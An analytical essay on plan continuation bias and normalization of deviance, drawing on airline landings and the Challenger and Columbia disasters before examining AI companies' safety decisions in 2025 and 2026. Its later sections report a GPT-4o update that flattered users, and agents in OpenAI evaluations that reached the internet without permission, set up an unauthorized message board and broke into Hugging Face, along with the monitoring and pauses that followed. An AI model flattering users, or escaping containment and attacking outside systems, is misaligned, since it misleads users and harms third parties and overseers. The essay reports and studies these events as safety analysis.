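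Keil and colleagues describe how this leads people to opposite conclusions about software. Some practitioners think that runaway projects are rare but conspicuous, while others think that organizations hide most of their failures. Keil and colleagues' survey of auditors supports the second view, but auditors may see more than their share of troubled projects. They may also see less than their share, because the organizations that employ them tend to manage projects better.

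Even a complete count of projects would not show how often organizations were wrong to continue, because continuing a project that will probably fail can be the right decision. Conter and Ion (2025) found that only 20.8% of drugs entering phase I win approval, but companies are right to test many of them anyway. Under Guedj and Scharfstein's rule, nine in ten of a firm's drugs could fail without the firm having made a mistake, if the drugs were valuable enough.

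Comparing organizations helps only if they face similar choices. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so differences in success rates can reflect what each firm chose to test as well as how good it is at testing. Ideally, we would compare the weakest projects that each organization was willing to continue. If those projects nearly always fail at one firm and often succeed at another, the first firm is probably continuing projects too readily. The single success among 31 phase II drugs at the cash-rich early-stage firms is about as close as the available data come to this comparison, and it suggests that those firms continue projects too readily.

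There will be far fewer decisions to compare for AI companies, and decisions to stop will be harder to judge than decisions to continue. Serious harm from a newly trained system may make it obvious that training it was a mistake. But if a company stops, nobody will find out whether the next system would have been safe, and competitors, investors and some of its staff will be able to say for years that it stopped unnecessarily.

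## Why do crews press on with a plan after conditions change?

Airline crews have minutes to decide whether to abandon a plan, while drug companies and utilities may take months or years to decide whether to stop a project. Because radar and flight recorders also cover uneventful flights, researchers can count the risky plans that ended well along with those that ended in accidents. Pilots call plan continuation bias "press-on-itis."

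### Two bad landings

On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 was approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm moved towards the airport. The pilots had seen lightning and the storm on radar, but it was not yet clear whether they would land before it arrived. Controllers then reported shifting winds, followed by gusts, heavy rain and poor visibility. The crew changed runways to suit the wind, tried a short visual approach to save time, switched to an instrument approach as the weather got worse, and landed. They had forgotten to arm the wing panels that help a plane brake. The plane left the runway at high speed, and 11 people died, including the captain.

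Berman and Dismukes (2006) discuss this accident in *Pressing the Approach* as part of a NASA study of 19 airline accidents, in which they found plan continuation bias in at least nine. They argue that almost any experienced crew could have made similar errors if it knew only what this crew knew at each moment. They base this judgement on accident records, but they explain in detail how such errors could happen.

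Signs of trouble arrive one at a time, and each is weak or ambiguous. A busy pilot can keep only a few pieces of information in mind and soon forgets them, so the crew may never combine the reports and recognize the storm. Pilots who expect the runway to be clear are also less likely to notice signs that it isn't. Pressing on makes the approach harder to fly, which leaves the crew less attention for judging whether it will work. As the runway gets closer, no single report forces them to reconsider.

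A simple calculation shows how much it can matter that evidence arrives piecemeal. Suppose a crew starts with a 1% estimate that the storm has reached the runway, then hears five independent reports, each twice as likely if the storm is there as if it isn't. Combining all five would raise the estimate to 24%, but a crew that weighed each report against its original 1% estimate and then forgot the report would never go above 2%.

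Crews can also see clear warning signs without knowing what they mean. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, too high and too fast. At 1,000 feet, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the intended rate. The captain thought the landing would work, and no instrument showed whether the plane could stop in time. The first officer saw that the approach broke the limits but stayed quiet because the captain was already trying to correct it. The plane ran off the end of the runway and crossed a street, seriously injuring two passengers.

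Reviews of multiple accidents suggest that crews often press on with a plan after conditions change. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Orasanu and Martin (1998) report in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* that poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them. According to *Continuation Bias*, an aviation safety reference article, almost 75% of those errors were decisions to continue with the original plan despite signs that favoured another. But these reviews cover only flights that ended in accidents, and the reviewers knew how each one ended. Researchers need to look at ordinary flights to learn how often crews press on and how often it matters.

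### Flying through storms near the airport

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) matched radar tracks to weather data for about 4,300 flights arriving in Dallas-Fort Worth on nine stormy days in 1997. It found 1,952 encounters with storm cells and recorded whether each plane flew through the storm or around it.

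Controllers expect pilots to start asking for a way around rain once it reaches the third of six levels of intensity. Pilots flew through rain at least that heavy in 157 of 611 encounters (26%) more than 25 km from the airport, and in 266 of 297 (90%) within 25 km. The strength of the storm predicted well what a pilot would do farther out, but no weather measurement did so close to the airport.

Plan continuation bias would predict this, but Rhoda and Pawlak did not interview the pilots and say their data can't explain the difference. Near the airport, a detour can mean losing a place in the landing queue and flying much farther. The plane is also often below the most intense part of the storm, where its own radar is less useful. Part of the change in behaviour may therefore be a reasonable response to the greater disadvantages of a detour and poorer information.

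Two other patterns help explain this a little. Pilots flew through heavy weather in 56% of encounters when another plane had used the same route in the previous ten minutes, and in 26% when none had. The earlier plane's safe passage is evidence that the route is safe, but dangerous winds can develop in the few minutes before the next plane arrives. Pilots running late also took more chances. Away from the airport, they flew through heavy weather in 14 of 36 encounters, compared with 31 of 175 for pilots who were not late. Being late is a weaker reason to continue, since it doesn't make a storm any safer, though a late plane may have less fuel for a detour.

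Muthard and Wickens (2003) asked pilots in a simulator to choose a flight path and then monitor it. The pilots often failed to revise it after changes in weather or traffic had made it the worse choice. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) had pilots fly a simulated cross-country trip by sight and sent them into bad weather either early or late in the trip. Pilots who met it early flew farther into it before diverting, and judged the weather more favourably, than those who met it late.

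### How often do crews abandon an unstable landing?

Landings give researchers a clearer test, because airlines write down in advance when crews should abandon them. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes an approach as unstable if the plane reaches the runway too high, too fast, out of line or not set up to land. Guidelines from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation call for an immediate go-around if an approach becomes unstable below 1,000 feet when pilots are relying on instruments, or below 500 feet when they can see. In a go-around, the crew stops descending, climbs away and tries again.

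Crews rarely abandon a landing when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those cases. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators, reports the same 3% for American flights between 2015 and 2018 in *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022). For egregious cases the figure was 16%, so crews respond to how bad an approach is but still usually land.

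The 3% go-around rate depends on what counts as an unstable approach. Most airline rules call for a go-around when a plane breaks one limit, while the US aviation regulator's monitoring programme may require more than two broken limits before it counts an approach as unstable. The rate also varies greatly between airlines. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their crews go around in nearly 100% of the cases where they should. If those accounts are accurate, crews can go around far more often than the usual 3%.

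### How many of the continued landings end badly?

Very few do, though the usual statistics count accidents rather than continued approaches, so the risk takes some working out. IATA's *Unstable Approaches* (2016), from the airlines' trade association, reports that 65% of accidents between 2011 and 2015 happened during approach or landing, and that an unstable approach was a factor in 14% of those. Suppose that two flights in every million have an accident, roughly the rate at the time, and that 4% of approaches are unstable:

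2 × 0.65 × 0.14 ≈ 0.18 accidents per 40,000 unstable approaches

An estimated one in about 220,000 unstable approaches ends in an accident, compared with about one in 860,000 stable ones, so an unstable approach is roughly four times as dangerous. Continuing the approach may not cause all of the difference, because bad weather and awkward airports can lead to both unstable approaches and accidents. The sources also define an unstable approach in somewhat different ways.

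Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could have prevented 54% of all accidents. The maximum implied by IATA's figures is 9% (0.65 × 0.14). The 54% estimate is higher partly because it includes flights that were stable until the landing itself. It also doesn't subtract accidents that additional go-arounds would cause. Pilots told the project that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits.

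So a captain who lands after a slightly unstable approach may well be making the safer choice, and the 97% is a poor estimate of how often crews decide badly. It is more worrying that crews continued 84% of egregious approaches, though that figure also does not show how often going around would have been safer.

### What pilots said afterwards

The Foundation's project surveyed 2,340 pilots about recent unstable approaches. If pilots had both landed after an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, the survey randomly assigned them to describe either their latest such landing or their latest such go-around. Pilots rated what had influenced them from 1 to 4, where 4 is a strong influence.

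| Influence on the decision | Pilots who landed | Pilots who went around |
|---|---|---|
| Their own experience | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Competence of the crew | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Weather | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| Pressure from other pilots | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Fatigue | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| Commercial pressure, such as passengers' connections | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| How unstable the aircraft was | 1.57 | 2.98 |
| Fuel | 1.38 | 1.25 |
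| Pressure from the company | 1.25 | 1.27 |

People in the industry who discussed the problem for the Flight Safety Foundation suggested that pilots continued unstable approaches because of pride, company pressure, low fuel and fatigue. The pilots gave company pressure and fuel little weight. The biggest difference between pilots who landed and those who went around was in whether they thought the instability had been risky or unmanageable. Those who landed gave an average of 2.36 out of 6, compared with 4.20 for those who went around. Pilots who landed also tended to think their company's criteria for going around were unrealistic.

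Someone had prompted the crew to go around in 56% of the go-arounds but only 13% of the unstable landings. This fits the Burbank accident, in which the first officer said nothing.

Pilots were randomly assigned an event to describe, but not the conditions they had faced. Those who went around were more likely to have met wind shear, poor visibility or a wet or icy runway, so some of the pilots who landed had less reason to go around. Pilots may also have remembered a successful landing as safer than it looked at the time. Yet those who landed agreed on average (4.15 out of 6) that they should not have done so, even though most described the landing as normal. They may have overstated their regret because they were answering a safety survey, but they were not simply defending what they had done.

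### What the bias adds to sunk costs

Plan continuation bias can occur without a sunk cost or a wish to justify an earlier choice. The captain at Burbank could have started another approach, giving up only the current one. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare's result supports this, because pilots who had already flown farther diverted sooner when they met bad weather. If time already spent had been driving them, we would expect them to have pressed on longer.

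Being close to the goal seems to affect whether people press on, both in the air and in experiments on escalation. But closeness depends on how much remains to be done rather than how much has already been put in. A pilot two minutes from the runway can have a strong reason to land, however long the flight has been.

Why people persist with a plan affects who should review it. If they persist to defend their own decisions, handing the decision to someone else should help, as it seems to have done at the banks that admitted more bad loans after managers left. But a newcomer who joins partway through and sees only the latest small update could still have plan continuation bias, like everyone else. To correct for it, the newcomer would need to see all the evidence together and ask whether the plan would be worth starting today.

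### A training run already in progress

An AI company partway through training a model resembles a flight crew on approach to landing in some ways. The company may have a planned release date, and the final weeks can feel like the last few miles of a flight. Staff get evidence gradually as they test saved versions of the model, and one slightly worse result seldom seems like enough reason to stop. Training also continues unless somebody intervenes, as a plane's descent does.

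An early approval can make crews more likely to press on. In many cockpits, the pilots check at a set height whether the approach is stable, and the pilot flying may answer "Landing". Blajev and Curtis argue that crews then tend to stop reconsidering whether to land, though they can still abandon the landing and go around until the engines go into reverse after touchdown. A company that approves a training run at the start could likewise treat later warnings as problems to manage within the run, without asking again whether to continue it.

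A crew has minutes and must keep flying while it thinks, so overload explains much of what goes wrong. A company has weeks or months, can keep written records and can call a meeting, so it should be less prone to the bias, at least where the cause is limited attention. But somebody still has to put the records together, and if AI agents produce research faster than people can read it, the people supervising the agents may become as overloaded as a crew in a storm.

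Pilots also train for the alternative to landing, the go-around, and a successful one usually adds only minutes to the flight. An AI company can save a half-trained model and pause, but it may never have rehearsed doing so, and Amodei considers even a six-week delay very substantial. In this respect, the aviation record probably understates how hard it would be for an AI company to stop. However, a company can leave a saved model unused for as long as it likes, whereas a plane has to land before its fuel runs out.

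## How does a warning sign come to be accepted as normal?

Most pilots who land after an unstable approach describe the landing as normal, which could be a sign of normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined that term after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct, because the official investigation had portrayed managers as breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes checking the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures and finding that managers had followed the rules each time. Vaughan then had to explain how those rules had come to permit flights with a seal that NASA knew was not working as designed.

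### How the standard for the O-rings moved

Technicians assembled the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage.

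On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, and NASA later changed the putty. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, and classed the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such parts to have a working backup, so in March 1983 managers signed a waiver and the flights continued.

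Gas damaged two more joints in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could burn no more than 0.090 inches into a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight on that basis. In a little over two years, the standard had moved from no damage to damage that could come within 0.005 inches of the depth tested.

In 1985, after worse damage, managers put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. The booster project manager then waived it before each remaining flight that year. The commissioners thought he was ignoring a rule. Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record of that review.

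Vaughan identified a sequence of five steps that engineers and managers repeated from launch to launch:

1. Engineers find damage that could be a sign of danger.
2. They officially acknowledge it.
3. They analyse the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

Each time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted before rather than with the original design. A safe flight then made the latest decision a precedent for the next one.

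The evidence at each step was also easy to misread. Damage on one flight might be followed by a fix and several clean flights. Some damage seemed to come from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that it no longer alarmed anyone. By the Commission's list, two of the first nine flights came back with signs of heat or gas on the joint O-rings, as did 12 of the next 15. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the seals, which probably blew more holes in the putty and caused part of the increase. That explanation made the damage look predictable, though the joint was no safer.

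The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last were weaker evidence that the shuttle was safe than they seemed. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, all 24 would have been safe 38% of the time. Even with a 12% chance, all 24 would have been safe about once in 20 attempts. This assumes that the flights were alike, but the joint temperature was 31°F at the last launch and had never been below 53°F at an earlier one.

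### Who had to prove what

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, and 34 people in three places discussed it by telephone for two and a half hours. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, compares how managers treated worried engineers in both cases. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but on the Challenger call managers wanted them to show that it was unsafe.

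The engineer Roger Boisjoly could argue that cold made the seals worse but had no data to show by how much. Thiokol's managers met separately, voted without the engineers, and withdrew the recommendation.

The engineers lacked data partly because NASA had already accepted the risk. In 1985 they had realized that they needed to test the rings at low temperatures, but the tests were given low priority, even though the results could have changed NASA's mind.

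The flight records contained a pattern, at least in hindsight. On all four earlier flights with joints colder than 65°F, heat or gas had reached the rings in at least one joint between booster segments, the type that failed on Challenger. This had happened on only 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 250 times. But if the joints at the rocket nozzles are also counted, 10 of the 19 warmer flights had damage, and chance would produce that split about one time in nine. Even a careful analyst might not have been able to prove from these records that the flight was unsafe, and nobody could have proved that it was safe, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

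Vaughan emphasizes that managers and engineers had accepted the risk together until that evening, and that the engineers who opposed the launch had produced the analyses that supported earlier launches. But in a January 1979 memo, NASA engineers had called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable", and the Presidential Commission found no reply to it. Leon Ray, who drafted the memo, later helped to modify the joint and, by Vaughan's account, came to regard the remaining risk as acceptable. His change of view fits the theory, but the memo shows that some people noticed the standard moving.

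### The foam that hit Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punctured a wing. The shuttle's original design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam may have come off on every flight. After the first strikes, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate them. NASA already expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles between flights, so foam strikes came to look like a maintenance problem.

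NASA had recorded every earlier known loss of foam from the bipod ramp, a part of the tank, as an anomaly. When a large piece came off the ramp in October 2002 and hit a booster, managers gave it the lower status of an "action" item. They set the deadline for dealing with it after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's launch.

Engineers saw in launch videos that foam had hit Columbia and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Before Challenger, too, the people who were worried had to prove their case without the evidence they needed.

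NASA did halt launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts that clearly could destroy a shuttle. So schedule pressure alone can't explain why it kept flying with eroded O-rings and loose foam. Like the people in Bowen's experiments, NASA's managers were much better at stopping when the evidence was clear.

Seventeen years and 87 successful missions separated the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and NASA had replaced or moved the managers it blamed for the first. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that newcomers tend to accept an established practice once they learn the reasoning behind it. NASA's reforms after Challenger may even have added to the problem, since many people there believed the agency had changed too much to repeat its mistake. This is less hopeful than the evidence from banks, because a new manager can recognize a predecessor's bad loan as a mistake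 but may not see an inherited safety standard as one.

Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, and the Board deliberately compared its evidence with her account of Challenger, so Columbia is not an independent test of her theory. Still, the change in the foam's status and the postponed deadline were in NASA's own records, where anyone could have found them.

### What people learn from a near miss

Experiments can show that surviving a danger causes people to take more risk, which case histories can't. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a failed one, or one that survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

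In another experiment, participants decided whether a simulated Mars rover should drive on when a severe storm was likely. They knew such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

Surviving several storms is some evidence that a rover is tougher than expected and could justify a modest change in behaviour, but both groups accepted the 40% figure. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses lower the felt risk. If so, giving decision-makers an accurate probability may not be enough to correct the effect.

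A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, someone whose house comes through a hurricane untouched may conclude that the house is strong, but is more likely to prepare for the next storm if a tree fell a metre from the bedroom.

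*Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports that people find near misses reassuring more often than not. But the effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast soon afterwards. The researchers found no sign that the first miss had made people ignore the second warning.

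An organization's messages also seem to affect how its staff judge near misses. In three further studies, MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after reading messages that stressed accountability, the project's importance or caution about risk. An AI company could describe the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a problem that testing had uncovered, or as one that might have done far more damage with more capable agents. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the experiments suggest that staff who hear the first would be more willing to continue.

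### Does it happen outside NASA?

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and narrowed 147 papers to 33 about industries where errors can injure or kill people. Fourteen covered healthcare, nine covered energy and processing industries such as oil and chemicals, and the rest covered fields such as railways, aviation and firefighting.

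The same themes recurred across the papers, including pressure to produce, leaders' attitudes, and a lack of bad consequences when people broke a rule. For example, hospital staff disconnected patients' monitors early to free up operating rooms, and train drivers passed so many caution signals that they gave them little attention. Some papers suggest that a new protective measure can lead people to take more risk, because they see it as a solution when it was meant only as a last defence. A company that adds automated monitoring to a model it does not fully trust could make that mistake.

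The review shows that people in many industries find the idea useful, but not how common the process is. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", so they would find the process in every industry those papers covered. Most of the literature is conceptual, and they did not score the quality of the studies. Some differences between industries are also large, with desensitization to risk appearing in 8 of the 9 energy and processing papers but only 3 of the 14 healthcare papers.

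### Are AI companies doing the same?

In December 2025, Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* drew attention to an essay by Johann Rehberger on AI products that act on material from untrusted sources. Rehberger argued that companies were relaxing their safeguards because they mistook the absence of a successful attack so far for security.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a broader argument about the companies that build the most capable systems. They compare these companies with the organizations behind Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms:

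| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule put the burden of proof on those urging caution | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, does the same |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle that returned made the next launch easier to approve | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
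| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, safety information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not influence decisions about release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence for the mechanisms is uneven. Barkett and colleagues support the claim that the burden of proof has shifted mostly with general work on AI races, including a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model, and cite no records of decisions inside a company. Their evidence for structural secrecy includes safety researchers who resigned and criticized their employers. Those accounts are relevant but may not be representative, because satisfied employees had less reason to leave or speak out. The evidence on oversight is better because companies publish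 policies that show who enforces them.

Past success may give more false assurance about AI than it did about the shuttle. Shuttle flights used much the same machine, so a safe flight was at least some evidence about the next one. An AI company that releases a model without incident learns less about a more capable successor, which may behave differently and be able to do more harm.

Delegating alignment to AI could also worsen what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is even when nobody is concealing it. Before a shuttle launch, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but the final review covered only two pages in ten minutes and omitted the doubts. A summary of thousands of AI-run experiments for a company's executives would have to leave out even more.

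### How far does the comparison hold?

Researchers usually discover normalization of deviance after a disaster, when they know which accepted risk to trace back. NASA listed over 700 shuttle parts in the same category as the booster joint, so it flew with hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Most of those accepted risks never led to an accident, and few people have studied them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence appears only after a failure, and that their three cases show how the process works rather than how often it ends badly.

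Organizations sometimes relax a standard because they have learned that it was stricter than necessary. Sedlar and colleagues cite research showing that NASA staff reported fewer anomalies as missions accumulated before each shuttle accident. The original researchers thought staff had stopped regarding some events as anomalies, but staff would also have reported fewer if the programme was maturing and solving its problems.

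One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the organization can explain the problem it has decided to tolerate. The Board wrote that the shuttle's engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why". A correct explanation should also predict what happens next. Thiokol's first explanation did not, because gas kept damaging O-rings after NASA changed the putty. A company that relaxes a rule about its models should be able to say what it has learned about their behaviour and what result would show that it was wrong.

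AI companies are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was. They employ safety teams and discuss the risks in public. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness won't prevent the process while the pressures behind it remain, but admit that this is hard to verify. NASA's history partly supports this. Vaughan's book on Challenger came out in 1996, seven years before the loss of Columbia, so NASA had a detailed account of the pattern and still repeated it. But NASA's staff didn't generally think the account described them, whereas some people at AI companies already worry that it describes them.

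Barkett and colleagues argue that the lack of a settled standard makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. They have a point, but the lack of a standard also weakens their use of the term "normalization of deviance". Vaughan could show that NASA had departed from a standard because, under the design, gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings. Nobody has an equivalent specification for an aligned AI system, so when a company tolerates some misbehaviour in a model, it is often unclear whether the company has lowered its standard or never had one.

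The comparison works best where a company has written down its own limits. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether companies revise their safety policies after getting new safety information, which would suggest learning, or after competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization.

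## What have AI companies done when safety evidence was unclear?

To tell whether AI companies are learning or lowering their standards, outsiders need to know what the companies decided, what they knew at the time and what they changed afterwards. Outsiders can trace this for several decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 and 2026, though most of the detail comes from the companies themselves, usually after they knew how the decision had turned out.

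### An update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and agreed too readily. A week later OpenAI described its decision to release the update in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it in a comparison had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update based on the measured results.

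No rule prevented OpenAI from releasing the update. Its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, but not flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The mistake was easy to reverse because the company could restore the previous version.

The good results were also less independent than they looked, because users' approval had helped to cause the flattery and then helped the model pass its checks. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

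### A risk Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models, required ASL-3 for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who planned without it. Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached the policy's threshold, which it had ruled out for every earlier model.

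These included programs that screen conversations for dangerous content and, as Anthropic explained when it introduced them, a wider monitoring system to catch people who get around the screening. The company admitted that the measures might sometimes affect legitimate questions. The cost seems to have been modest, as Anthropic intended. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thought the rest of the industry might become more careful if Anthropic could restrain itself without an economic hit.

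The rule put the burden of proof on the company, so unclear evidence led to more protection, as its designers intended. But Anthropic both wrote the rule and judged whether it had complied. The ASL-3 standard required measures that would "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and Anthropic assessed its own safeguards against seven criteria. Eight days before the release, it had also revised the part of the standard on model theft so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since few companies can stop a determined insider, but Anthropic relaxed it just as it was about to apply.

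### Asking the staff

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy is more relevant to plans that delegate alignment work to AI. It applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a case that the danger from the model pursuing misaligned goals was under control.

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to show that a model fell short of this threshold, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model.

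In their first answers, five of the 16 respondents had indicated that the model could already do this or probably could soon. Anthropic contacted those five and found that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card describes no similar check on the other 11.

Rechecking only one side's answers can make a survey less accurate. Suppose eight of 16 people think a model has crossed a threshold and eight think it hasn't, but two people on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. The errors cancel, so the first count is eight to eight, which is right. If the company then rechecks only those who said yes, it corrects two mistakes but misses the two people who mistakenly said no, and the count becomes six to ten.

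In this case the survey probably made little practical difference, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic also said it expected such judgements to become more ambiguous. But the method would matter more if a "yes" meant stopping, since the 16 people surveyed work for the company whose plans they would interrupt.

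### Dropping the promise to pause

In the same month, Anthropic changed the policy itself. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold if the required safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it was handling risks. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the change in effect allowed Anthropic to release a model it considered dangerous if competitors had already released comparably risky ones.

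Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the company wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism. A spokeswoman told Time that policymakers had shifted towards competitiveness and that safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

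Anthropic also gave a reason that has less to do with rivals. It wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds but no one could say whether they had passed them, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic described the ambiguity honestly, but it responded by removing the requirement to stop, when it could have chosen a threshold that is easier to measure or stopped earlier to leave a margin for error.

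### Eight weeks of warning signs

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face resulted from at least one earlier decision by OpenAI to carry on despite warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had crashed an internal software service, the security team opened an incident. It blocked a known way in, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

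By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and set up a new message board, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sightings. The problem was that the organization's knowledge from May had not reached the leaders who handled the July incident, and they had not understood the significance of the message board. Repairing the visible fault and continuing was reasonable given what they knew, as NASA's early changes to the putty may have been.

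OpenAI also had not applied its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to these evaluations. The company found afterwards that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's response was the most substantial in the public record up to then. It locked away the model that had led the attack and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in this training for the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored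 models.

Under one of OpenAI's new rules, when the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An unclear alert therefore stops the work, whereas unclear evidence did not stop the Challenger launch. But the rule covers only a single run, and OpenAI has published no equivalent for deciding whether to build the next model.

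In its response, OpenAI also gave AI a larger role in keeping AI safe. Automated investigators now examine what agents do, and OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Someone who thinks the plan is failing could call this escalation of commitment. OpenAI could reply that no human team can read the output of thousands of agents, so the realistic alternative is less monitoring. Both arguments are reasonable, and the incident doesn't show which is right.

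Anthropic behaved similarly but disclosed it later. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it revealed that it had paused some training after Claude models took unauthorized actions in tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the second leading company to do so.

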